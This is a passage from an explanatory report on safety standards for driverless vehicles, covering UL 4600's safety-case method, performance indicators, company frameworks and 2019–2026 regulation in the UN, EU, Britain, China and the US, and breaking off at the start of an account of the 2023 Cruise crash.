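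In October 2026, ISO registered the first two parts of a full international standard to follow it. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology. Later parts are to add detail for particular methods. Machine learning is the only method named in the registered scope, which does not mention end-to-end driving or foundation models.

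## UL 4600: a standard for the safety argument, 2018 to 2023

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves each project to make its own safety argument. UL 4600, which UL published more than four years earlier, on 1 April 2020, is a standard for that argument. It applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. A company may design such a vehicle however it likes, but to conform to the standard it must write a safety case and work through almost 300 pages of things that could make the case wrong.

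### How UL came to write it

The project began about a month after the Tempe crash. On 26 April 2018, Mike Wagner spoke at a UL event. He was chief executive of Edge Case Research, which works on the safety of autonomous systems. Deborah Prince, a UL standards manager, then approached him about developing a standard, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The lead technical contributor was Philip Koopman, Edge Case Research's chief technology officer and an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The 2019 white paper took its doer/checker design from him and Wagner.

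UL showed the text to outsiders before the vote. Prince and Koopman presented it to regulators, policymakers and journalists in October 2019, in the *UL 4600 General Stakeholder Webinar*. UL (2019) also released the 13 December voting draft to the public, and nearly all of it appears unchanged in the first edition.

A panel of 31 experts approved the standard after hundreds of comments. The panel's members came from developers such as Argo AI, Aurora and Uber, from Intel and Nissan, and from an insurer, universities, the US Department of Transportation and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group. Waymo was not a voting member. Nat Beuse represented Uber. He was head of safety at its self-driving division, which had no safety department when its car killed Elaine Herzberg. In the consumer group's podcast episode *UL 4600*, Prince later explained that UL balances the votes among producers,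 suppliers, testers, government, academics and users. More than 200 other stakeholders could propose changes but not vote.

The panel standardised the argument because its members' vehicles used different sensors and software and were intended for different places. Prince doubted that the panel could have finished one set of technical rules for all of them even in five years. Koopman compared the approach with medical device standards, such as those for infusion pumps, which help manufacturers avoid overlooking known hazards.

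### Three editions

The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), was a general framework for autonomous systems, with cars and light vans as its example. It acknowledged that many of its entries would suit other machines, but UL had not tried to cover those machines thoroughly.

Seven task groups worked on the second edition, which came out on 15 March 2022. They cleaned up safety case terminology and revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) also lists a new requirement that an authorised occupant be able to get out safely on demand, unconditionally. The change with the widest effect expanded the independent assessor's duties.

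UL had meanwhile started a separate standard for driverless trucks, UL 4600-2. Its panel decided that trucks did not differ enough from cars to need one, and UL merged the two panels, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*. The third edition, dated 17 March 2023, brought trucks into the main text, mostly through examples, according to *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). In one example, a truck drives along a paved median to get round a blocked road and may face oncoming traffic.

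UL has not published a fourth edition so far. In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021), Koopman expected a new edition every year or two. But in June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's shop still listed UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) as the most recent edition, and in August the catalogue of GlobalSpec, which sells technical standards, had nothing later. The current text therefore predates ISO/PAS 8800 and carmakers' plans to put language models in control of vehicles.

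### Claims, arguments and evidence

Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of Edge Case Research, reduced the method to three questions for a mining industry audience: what "safe" means, why the company thinks its vehicle is safe, and where the data is. A claim answers the first question, an argument the second, and evidence the third.

Engineers usually draw the result as a tree. The top claim might be that a driverless taxi is acceptably safe to operate in a certain city. Engineers divide it into smaller claims, such as those about braking, perception and maintenance, and divide those again until each is narrow enough for a test report or a set of records to support it. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how such a tree can fail if the evidence at the bottom is weak, the division leaves out a necessary claim, or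 the world changes so that an assumption is no longer true. Even a good tree can show only that the top claim is probable.

UL 4600 uses the word "item" for everything the safety case covers, which includes the vehicle and anything else its safety depends on. If a planning service in the cloud chooses the route, the service is part of the item. If the safety case depends on a mechanic cleaning the sensors at a nightly inspection, the inspection is also part of the item.

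UL 4600 lets developers choose their own process. They must keep a hazard log, but they can use any reasonable method to find the hazards. They can also use other standards within the safety case, such as ISO 26262 for the brakes and ISO 21448 for the limits of a camera. Koopman describes UL 4600 as an umbrella over such standards, used to check that together they leave nothing out. He says it covers all the functions of Level 4 and Level 5 systems, and the functions of a Level 3 system that do not involve the driver.

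### Prompt elements

The core of the standard, chapters 5 to 17, consists of numbered clauses, each of which is a requirement. Most of the text is in the lists beneath the clauses, whose entries UL calls prompt elements. An entry may be a hazard, a condition, a method or a known mistake. Some entries cover lightning striking a moving car or detecting black tyre tread on fresh black asphalt.

Prompt elements come in four grades of obligation: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. According to Ratiu and colleagues, a developer is required to use performance indicators where evidence is difficult to reproduce, and to consider with every software update whether those indicators need to change. Measuring the company's safety culture is only highly recommended, although the NTSB traced the failures behind the Tempe crash to a poor safety culture. Other entries, marked as pitfalls,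 describe past mistakes to avoid.

The scope of UL (2023) includes some very messy situations. One is a fire scene with hoses across the road, dead traffic lights, falling debris and injured people hailing driverless cars to take them to hospital. Another is a farm field used for overflow parking, with cows, hay bales and nobody directing traffic.

A company has to consider the entry about parking among cows and argue that the risk is acceptable, but it does not have to build a car that can park there. Often the easiest way is to exclude the situation from the operational design domain (ODD), though the exclusion then needs its own argument. For instance, a company that excludes unpaved roads without lane markings may rely on a map to keep its cars away from them. It must also explain how the map will be updated quickly when resurfacing temporarily removes a road's markings.

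Koopman told Mobility Engineering that people see the thickness of the document and think they have to do all of it, when they "only have to do the stuff that matters". The lists are meant to keep design teams from missing something that matters, and they work best against dangers that someone has already met or imagined. UL describes the lists as non-exhaustive and expects teams to add their own entries. It describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

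### Adding up the risk

ISO 26262 deals with hazards one at a time. UL 4600 also requires developers to consider their sum. As Koopman and Widen explain, an item is safe under UL 4600 if the risk that remains after all precautions is acceptable for the item as a whole, as the safety case defines it. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of a type of loss per kilometre and *s*ᵢ its severity, the total is

*R* = Σ *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

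Risks that look negligible individually can add up. Suppose engineers identify 1,000 independent ways a car could kill someone and reduce each to once in 10 billion km. Together they would cause one fatal crash every 10 million km, about 23 times the rate for American drivers, based on the white paper's figures.

UL 4600 also defines loss more broadly, to include damage to property or the environment and injury to animals as well as harm to people. If a car reliably avoids people but runs over dogs, its safety case must include that risk.

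Adding up different kinds of losses requires a way to compare them, which UL considered an ethical question and left out of scope. Each developer therefore has to decide, for example, how many dented bumpers are as bad as a broken leg, and two developers with identical crash records could arrive at different totals.

### Training data and perception

Chapter 8 of the 2019 voting draft has separate sections on sensing, perception and machine learning. The draft specifies claims, and manufacturers choose most of the evidence. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that the draft prescribes no particular tests of perception. To support the claim that perception performs acceptably (8.4.1), however, manufacturers must give at least the rates of false negatives (objects the system misses) and false positives ("ghosts" that are not there).

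Either figure would be easy to improve by making the other worse. A detector that reported a pedestrian in every image would never miss one. Even a low rate of false positives can be a nuisance. At 30 images a second, a false positive in 0.1% of images means one about every 33 seconds. The software can ignore objects that appear only briefly, but then it reacts later to real ones.

The draft does not set a maximum for either rate, and a single maximum would make little sense. Whether it is acceptable for a camera to miss 1% of pedestrians depends on what the car's other sensors detect and where the car drives.

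An average can also hide a fatal gap. Prince recalled a story Koopman used to tell about test data that was more than 90% accurate but completely missed yellow, the colour road workers in Pennsylvania wear. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the people near a road wear yellow, and a detector misses all of them and nobody else. It would detect 98% of people, but a vehicle relying on it would hit any road worker who stepped in front of it. Prince thought no developer's test data would still have that gap, because the story had spread so widely.

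UL 4600 explicitly covers biased or incomplete data, whether the developer uses it to train a network, to test it or to learn from experience on the road. It also covers imprecise simulation models and tools that fail. For each of these, the developer has to argue that the risk is acceptable despite the flaw. Appendix B of the white paper is more helpful to an engineer who wants to know which documents to produce at each stage of training, but UL 4600 is stricter about their purpose, since a dataset specification counts only if it supports a claim.

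### Safety performance indicators

A safety case rests on assumptions about the world, and some of them will be wrong, so UL 4600 calls for continued measurement. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an SPI as a measured value with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. The value has to come from observation, not from a theoretical estimate. If it crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the company has to correct the case.

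A number is an SPI only if it has both a threshold and a claim linked to it. How smoothly a car takes corners, for example, is an ordinary performance indicator of passenger comfort. It would become an SPI only if the safety case made a claim that depended on it.

Many SPIs make sense only for a whole fleet. Koopman and Kane imagine a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. A single incident does not show that the fleet has exceeded it. If incidents happen independently and the fleet's average rate exactly matches the budget, there is a 63% chance of at least one in the first 100 million km. The chance of four or more is only about 2%, so a fourth incident within that distance would be good reason to doubt that the fleet meets the budget.

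Lagging indicators count events that have already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators, like the white paper's leading measures, give early warning, such as how often one sensor misses a pedestrian that another detects. Ratiu and colleagues, who include engineers from Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD, cite a note in the standard that relying on lagging indicators alone is unacceptable. Developers must also collect violations and use them to improve the item. They can respond by lowering speeds, keeping cars out of an area or, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet.

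An SPI that stays within its threshold is much weaker evidence than one that crosses it, because the claim may be false in a way that the metric does not detect. Ratiu and colleagues add that a safety case is too large for engineers to attach an indicator to every claim, and that a warning may arrive too late to prevent a loss. They propose "meta-SPIs" to monitor the indicators. One would record every serious loss that occurred without any violation lower in the tree, because such a loss would mean that the early warnings had failed.

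### Snow outside the ODD

In one of UL's examples, a developer excludes snow from the ODD, so its cars do not set out when snow is forecast. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, so the safety case still has to cover snow that may start during a journey. The developer argues that the car can end the journey by stopping in its lane despite the snow. It also argues, with evidence, that snow is rare enough in that place that the added risk from these stops is acceptable.

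UL gives no figures, so the numbers here are illustrative. A company runs 200 driverless taxis in a city with mild winters, and the fleet drives 20 million km a year. The company decides that stops in unforecast snow may cause at most one crash per 100 million km, or 0.2 a year. About 120 of the taxis are on the road whenever unforecast snow falls.

| Claim | Evidence | SPI that would show it to be false |
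|---|---|---|
| Unforecast snow catches the fleet once a year on average | Twenty years of local weather records, compared with the forecasts for the same days | Four or more such snowfalls in 12 months |
| At most 1% of cars leave their lane while stopping in snow | 300 stops on a snow-covered test track, all within the lane | Five or more of 120 cars leave their lane in one snowfall |
| Another vehicle hits at most one in 1,000 stopped cars | Records of vehicles that broke down in snow, and simulated traffic | Two or more such collisions in 12 months |

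By the rule of three, 300 stops without a failure support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Suppose that simulation shows one in 20 cars that leave their lane hitting something. A stop then causes a crash with probability 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 while the car is braking, and 0.001 once it is stationary. The expected number of crashes is

1 snowfall × 120 cars × (0.0005 + 0.001) = 0.18 a year

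which is just within the budget of 0.2.

The argument depends heavily on how rare the snow is. With two surprise snowfalls a year, the expected number of crashes doubles to 0.36 and the claim of acceptable risk fails. The first SPI would probably not detect this soon, because even with a true average of two, four or more snowfalls would occur in only about 14% of years. A lower threshold would catch the error earlier but raise more false alarms. It might be better to count every unforecast snowfall in the region, including those at night when few taxis are out, since that would give more data without exposing any passengers.

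When an SPI crosses its threshold, the company has to find out why. The forecast may be poor, or the weather station may be at the airport while many of the taxis operate in the hills. The company could subscribe to a better forecast, suspend the service on cold days, or program the cars to pull off the road before they stop. It would then recalculate the risk.

Going through the prompt elements should show what this small case leaves out. The car has to recognise that it is snowing. Passengers might get out of a stopped taxi into moving traffic, as the 2022 edition entitles them to do. The calculation also treats the stops as separate events, although 120 cars would stop in the same city within minutes of one another and might block an ambulance.

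### Who checks the case

Two assessments establish conformance. The development team carries out the first, which UL called a "self-audit" in 2020 and a "self-assessment" from 2022. An independent assessor then carries out the second.

Koopman explained in 2021 that, under the first edition, the team's own experts judged the technical content, while the independent assessor mainly checked that the safety case was complete and its parts connected. This left the hardest judgements to the people with the greatest interest in the outcome. According to Koopman, the second edition, published in 2022, made the independent assessor responsible for the technical substance as well as the form. He published *The UL 4600 Guidebook* the same year.

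The drafters had called for external assessment in 2019, but the published standard requires only that the assessor be independent of the developers, so an employee in a separate department can qualify. Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. UL's standards organisation does not sell assessments, but a related commercial company does, and it has a seat on the panel.

UL 4600 does not require companies to publish the safety case, and there is no mark to put on the car. The assessor's report states how far the item conforms but does not disclose the contents of the case. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". This confidentiality protects trade secrets and probably made it easier for competitors to agree on the standard's text, but it also means that outsiders usually cannot tell how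 thorough a case is.

### What UL left out

When it announced the first edition, UL (2020) explained that UL 4600 does not define performance criteria or acceptable levels of risk, and that it has no requirements on the ethics of releasing a product or of how the product behaves. The standard does not cover liability either. There is a good argument for leaving the acceptable level of risk to governments, since a panel on which developers and suppliers vote is not the right body to decide how many deaths the public should accept. But until a government sets that level, each developer chooses its own, so two companies can both conform to the standard while one accepts ten times as much risk as the other.

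The effectiveness of human supervision is also out of scope. UL's text gives the example of a car that is never supposed to hand control to a passenger but does so anyway, with three seconds' warning. The standard covers the mistaken handover, but not whether three seconds is enough or whether the passenger can drive. Similarly, the car must respond properly to a remote driver's commands, but the standard does not cover whether a person can drive safely over a video link.

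Most of what went wrong in Tempe would fall outside UL 4600, because the standard does not cover road tests of prototypes to the extent that their safety depends on a person watching the road. A company could apply it to the unstable tracking and the braking delay, but the standard gives no guidance on how long one operator can stay alert or whether to cut the crew from two to one.

UL 4600 includes a general requirement for a security plan and some security items specific to autonomous vehicles, but UL's *Intent and key principles* describes the details of security as outside the current scope. The standard covers foreseeable misuse and physical attacks, such as someone damaging a sensor. It omits batteries, seat belts and other parts of vehicle safety that have little to do with autonomy.

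### Can a safety case do more than confirm what its author believes?

A developer who uses UL 4600 defines acceptable risk, selects the evidence, sets the thresholds and appoints the assessor. Critics of safety cases have long worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) traces the bias to the goal of a safety case, "to show that the system is safe". Someone with that goal will look for supporting test results and may not look hard for others. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) treats the bias as natural and notes that diligent outside reviewers are a good defence but are usually involved only occasionally, mostly towards the end.

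A safety case had already failed in British military aviation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) still uses the definition of a safety case that UL 4600 borrowed. The ministry had a safety case for its Nimrod surveillance aircraft when one caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared the case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the case had missed the key dangers. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for decades.

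So the problem raised in the objection has happened, even with an adviser from outside the manufacturer. The review cannot show how often it happens, because inquiries follow disasters and therefore miss the good safety cases that prevented crashes.

Koopman replies that developers have less freedom than they appear to. A company can choose its technology, he told Mobility Engineering, but "what you don't have flexibility in is in how you describe that it's safe". The prompt elements come from a panel that includes insurers, regulators and a consumer group, so the developer does not write its own list of dangers. If a company ignores a relevant entry, an assessor can find the omission without knowing much about the vehicle.

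This guards fairly well against omissions, and the Nimrod's safety case might have benefited from it. It works less well when a company addresses an entry with poor evidence. To detect poor evidence, an assessor needs technical knowledge and enough independence to give an employer bad news. The second edition increased the need for both, but the employer could still replace the assessor as easily as before.

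The other part of the reply is the SPIs. Koopman and Kane describe them as a way to notice that the safety case has a problem, so that the company can fix it. For example, if an optimistic engineer argued that snow is rare, recording a fifth snowfall would show that the argument was wrong. In this respect, the standard improves on a safety case that is filed away and never revisited. However, the company still chooses what to measure and where to set the threshold, and some violations will be discovered only because someone has been hurt.

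Other proposals would raise the doubts earlier. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis* recommends building the argument on hazard analyses, so that the evidence comes from people who were looking for problems. *Assurance 2.0* calls for a systematic search for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false, and a record of each one and the developer's answer to it. In the snow example, the weather station at the airport would be a defeater. A reviewer can go further and write a countercase, a full argument that the vehicle is *not* safe. Researchers were still developing ways to manage defeaters in 2026, when *Defeater Cards* proposed one.

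These techniques can improve an honest developer's safety case, but they do less about a developer who does not want to find problems. Koopman has not suggested that the standard alone solves this. In *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, slides for a talk at MIT, Koopman (2023) ranked the governance of deployment as the most important ethical issue and asked who decides what is safe enough, and based on what data. He also asked whether conformance to safety standards should remain optional.

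## How companies and regulators used these documents, 2019 to 2026

No law required developers to follow *Safety First for Automated Driving* or UL 4600, and those that did could keep the results private. Several still published part of their reasoning. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group released a *Safety Case Framework* on 16 July 2019, two weeks after the white paper came out and sixteen months after the Tempe crash. Its Creative Commons licence let other companies reuse it. The group's head of safety, Nat Beuse, told Mobility Engineering that the top-level claim was that Uber's vehicles were "sufficiently safe to be on public roads".

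### The frameworks of Uber, Aurora and Gatik

Uber divided its safety claim into five narrower ones. The first three were that the car drives proficiently when everything works, fails safely when something breaks, and withstands foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. The other two were that the company keeps improving the system and deserves the public's trust.

A framework like this is only the upper part of a safety case. An engineer at another company could read it and notice a missing claim, but Uber kept the test reports that would support the claims. No assessor could yet have found that the framework conformed to UL 4600, which UL published nine months later. Beuse, who had worked on the US government's five-star crash ratings, did not want a safety case to become a one-off stamp of approval. He also warned that you couldn't "pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it".

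Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, bought Uber's self-driving group in January 2021 and published its own framework that August. It kept the same five divisions and extended them to trucks. Aurora announced that it had completed the safety case for its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston, before starting the service in spring 2025. The public could read the framework and the company's summaries, but Aurora itself decided when the evidence was sufficient.

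Gatik, which delivers goods for companies including Walmart and Kroger, bases its safety case framework on UL 4600, according to the standard's publisher, UL Standards & Engagement. Gatik chose the standard because it covers driverless operation and doesn't favour any particular technology. The endorsement appears on the publisher's own website and doesn't include an assessor's name or findings.

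### How Waymo decided that a car was ready

Waymo (2020) published a fuller account of how it decides to put cars on the road without a driver. It had reviewed the available methods and found none sufficient on its own. It called the white paper a thorough summary with a thoughtful approach to testing. It noted that UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a design process. ISO 26262 had helped with hazard analysis but was "not a perfect fit" for a Level 4 system, partly because analysing items separately can miss hazards that arise when they interact. Waymo also found no agreement on how safe is safe enough, so it relied on its own combination of methods.

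By September 2020, Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of those miles without a human driver. The driverless miles, about 119,000 km, were less than half the average distance between crashes for a German driver. By the rule of three, even 20 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate was below 15 per 100 million miles, a limit about 14 times the American average. Waymo therefore needed other evidence, and much of it came from what it called simulated deployments.

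Engineers tested the software in two ways. They ran new software through recordings of earlier journeys. They also had a car drive on public roads with a trained operator, and whenever the operator took over, they simulated what would have happened otherwise. For example, if the operator brakes for a cyclist who pulls out, the simulation lets the software carry on driving, and a model of human behaviour determines whether the cyclist swerves. If the car and cyclist collide in the simulation, engineers estimate how severe the injuries would be.

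Waymo then compared the estimated collision rates with a human benchmark for the same operational design domain (ODD), giving the most weight to the most severe crashes. It also checked whether the car obeyed traffic rules and completed its trips. The weak point is the model of how other people react, because a model in which cyclists swerve too readily makes the software look safer than it is. Waymo acknowledged "a fair degree of uncertainty" about both human reactions and the benchmark.

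Waymo meant the benchmark to represent a "nominal safe driver". It thought that passing a learner's driving test would be too low a standard. It also rejected comparing an ADS only with drivers who were drunk, speeding or distracted, since the ADS would automatically do better. The benchmark was more demanding than the white paper's average driver, but outsiders could not tell by how much, because Waymo published neither the benchmark figures nor the scenarios and measures in its collision-avoidance tests, which it called proprietary.

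Each decision applied to a particular version of the system, vehicle and ODD. Major safety issues went to Waymo's Safety Board, made up of executives from its safety, engineering and product teams. The company approved a deployment if it judged that there was no unreasonable risk. On-call engineers could later take all or part of the fleet off the road. In this account, no outside assessor or authority had a vote.

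### Review by an authority

When rules require official approval, the developer no longer makes the final decision. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One text, the UN Regulation, is for countries where an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. The other, the Global Technical Regulation, can also serve countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

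Under the Global Technical Regulation, a manufacturer has four main duties, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026):

- It must run a safety management system, the set of procedures and responsibilities by which a company finds and controls risks.
- It must test the ADS in simulation, on a track and in real traffic.
- It must document a safety case for the whole driving task.
- After release, it must monitor the vehicles and report on them.

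These duties resemble what UL 4600 and the white paper had recommended. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that both drafts relied more on the safety case, management system and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The international association of carmakers welcomed the drafts. The motoring federation FIA also supported the rules, but its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they were a beginning and did not definitively validate the technology.

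The European Union already had a similar procedure. Regulation 2022/1426, in force since 2022, requires the manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle to submit a document describing its safety concept, similar in purpose to a safety case, to an approval authority. The authority, or a technical service acting for it, assesses the concept, audits the safety management system and has the vehicle tested.

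In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle only if the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. A "statement of safety principles" guides that judgement. The law commissions' report that led to the Act recommended that applicants submit a safety case, but the Act leaves the detailed requirements to regulations. The government planned to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

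China began by approving individual models. Four government bodies announced a pilot programme in November 2023, under which a manufacturer proposes a plan for testing and assessing a particular vehicle, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides whether to admit the vehicle. In December 2025 the ministry approved the first two Level 3 cars. One could drive itself at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing.

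An official reviewer has one clear advantage over the independent assessor in UL 4600, because the manufacturer can't replace an authority that gives it bad news. But an official reviewer may not be competent. The authority needs engineers who can recognise a weak argument about a neural network, and developers are competing to hire them too.

### The United States

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and oversees recalls afterwards. It came closest to reviewing safety cases in January 2025, when it proposed a voluntary programme called AV STEP. Applicants would have had to submit a safety case and an independent assessment of the technology and their safety management system, according to Covington's *NHTSA Proposes New Autonomous Vehicle Program* (2025).

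NHTSA (2025) hoped companies would join its programme to earn public trust, and expected insurers and state authorities to value its oversight. It limited the programme to vehicles that remained under the control of a manufacturer, developer, fleet operator or system integrator, which excluded Level 3 cars owned by private customers. Joining would also have given some companies a way to obtain exemptions from vehicle standards.

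NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, two days after the UN vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reported that NHTSA had concluded its newer policies, including an expanded exemption programme, served its aims better. The withdrawal dropped even a voluntary version of the reviews that the NTSB had recommended after Tempe.

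The agency now wants tests of what it calls behavioural competencies. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview published in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. The law also requires vehicle standards to be objective. A test might have a car approach a stopped school bus at a set speed and measure where the car stops. Different inspectors would get the same result, whereas assessors might disagree about whether a safety case is convincing.

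Morrison aims to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the national strategy of 3 September 2026 created no new obligations and that NHTSA was still preparing the notice that would start the rulemaking. The strategy commits the government to seek foreign recognition of the American self-certification system.

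Congress has considered two bills that would require a safety case. One of them, the BUILD America 250 Act, would apply to driverless trucks and other commercial vehicles. It directs the Department of Transportation to write a standard within two years, and manufacturers would have to use a safety case to show that their vehicles meet it. A House committee approved the bill 62 to 2 in May 2026 (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). UL Standards & Engagement promotes UL 4600 as a way to build such a case, but doesn't claim that the bill requires it.

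The SELF DRIVE Act would cover driverless vehicles more broadly. Under the draft discussed in January 2026, manufacturers would certify their own safety cases and submit them to NHTSA, according to Smart Cities Dive. States and cities could no longer regulate a vehicle's automated driving once its safety case was on file, even though nobody outside the company had approved it. They might still be able to regulate vehicles already in use.

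Committee members split along party lines over the bill, which sets a September 2027 deadline for federal standards, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. In its *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, the Eno Center for Transportation considered a law on passenger vehicles unlikely in this Congress, which ends in early January 2027. The truck bill had better prospects. In mid-November, petitioners were still urging Democrats to abandon a new transportation bill, presumably this one, according to Wilson's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026).

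### How safe the law says is safe enough

UL 4600 and the white paper did not specify an acceptable level of risk. The new rules are more specific about who decides that level than about what it should be.

| Rule | Who judges the evidence | Level of safety |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation, 2026 | Approval authority | No unreasonable risk |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval authority | No unreasonable risk, with an indicative figure for deaths |
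| Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Government | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and better road safety overall |
| China's pilot programme | Ministry | Decided by model, with limits on speed and roads |
| US truck bill, not yet law | Depends on the future standard | At least as safe as a human-driven vehicle |

The UN's Global Technical Regulation uses the term "unreasonable risk", as ISO 26262 does, and also leaves open how much risk is unreasonable. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the regulation does not set a single "bright-line" measure of performance. One national authority could therefore accept a risk that another would refuse under the same text.

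The British and American comparisons with human drivers could give opposite results for the same system. Suppose that drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers cause half of all road deaths while covering 5% of the distance. The death rate per kilometre for all other drivers is then 0.50 / 0.95, or about 53%, of the average. A system with 70% of the average death rate would satisfy the truck bill if the bill's standard used the average driver, but would fail a British test based on careful and competent drivers.

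The British Act also requires its safety principles to aim for roads that are safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. This aim is close to the white paper's positive risk balance. It now guides an official decision in Britain, but the Act doesn't specify how much safer the roads must be or how to calculate the improvement.

The EU comes closest to setting a numerical safety criterion. A footnote to its regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as a criterion for putting an ADS on the market. At an average of 40 km/h, that would be one death in 400 million km, 2.7 times as strict as the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, one in about 148 million km. But the EU figure is only indicative, and a manufacturer can use another measure if it demonstrates that the risk is reasonable.

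A binding number would still have required judgement. To demonstrate the EU rate with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death, which would take a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, a little over eight years. An authority that wants to decide sooner needs other evidence, as BMW and Waymo did. The number would still help by giving every manufacturer's argument the same target.

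### Whether binding standards are premature

Developers have good reasons to fear rules written too early. Many American vehicle standards assumed a human driver, and NHTSA was still trying to remove the resulting obstacles in 2026. The 1995 brake standard requires a pedal even in a car that no human will ever drive. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop that requirement for such cars while keeping its braking performance requirements. If regulators had written detailed rules for ADS sensors in 2019, they might now be trying to remove obstacles created by those rules too.

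Waymo's 2020 account supports a related objection. If specialists have no accepted way to compare an ADS with human drivers, a regulator that chooses one may reward the wrong behaviour. But Waymo also cited a 2017 RAND study, which estimated that waiting for nearly perfect vehicles could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths over many years. That estimate depends on automated vehicles already being somewhat safer than people when they go into wide use, and people outside a company cannot confirm this from evidence the company keeps confidential.

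By 2026 the American industry, which had earlier asked the government to stay out, wanted federal rules. Jeff Farrah, who heads its trade association, said in Axios' *Trump speeds rewrite of auto safety rules for the driverless era* (2026) that it would be "a dereliction of duty" for the federal government not to write modern rules. Much of the dispute is now about what should come first. Safety advocates told Axios that they did not object to removing outdated requirements but wanted NHTSA to set safety benchmarks for automated driving first. Cathy Chase of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety said there were no "independent assurances" that the technology was ready.

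Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has accepted part of the case for binding rules. In a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), he asked for mandatory safety management systems, national data-sharing, higher limits on deployment and a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. A mandatory safety management system would address one of Uber's main failures before the Tempe crash, but it would not let the public judge whether a particular vehicle was safe.

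The brake pedal is a strong argument against rules that prescribe a design, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to show their evidence to an authority. The UN rules require that evidence without telling manufacturers which sensors to use. NHTSA's objective tests would also leave companies free to choose their technology and would be easier to enforce. But manufacturers can tune software to a known list of tests, and a list written before the Tempe crash might well have tested pedestrian detection only at a crosswalk. A safety case can cover dangers that no test includes, as long as someone able to reject it reads it.

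Companies have a weaker case for keeping their acceptance criteria confidential than for keeping their software confidential. A company could publish the death rate it considers acceptable, its human benchmark and the thresholds of its safety performance indicators (SPIs) without revealing how its cars recognise a cyclist. Competitors would learn little from these criteria, but a city could use them to compare two operators before either had driven enough for its crash record to be informative. AV STEP would have made some information about its applicants and participants public. After its withdrawal, American developers can still choose whether to publish their criteria.

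## What driverless operation showed about the definition of safety, 2023 to 2026

In August 2023, California allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides at all hours throughout San Francisco. Until then, people arguing about how to define safety for a driverless car had relied mostly on forecasts and test results. Within two months they could also cite a serious injury, and by 2026 they had crash data from hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

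### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. The human driver fled.

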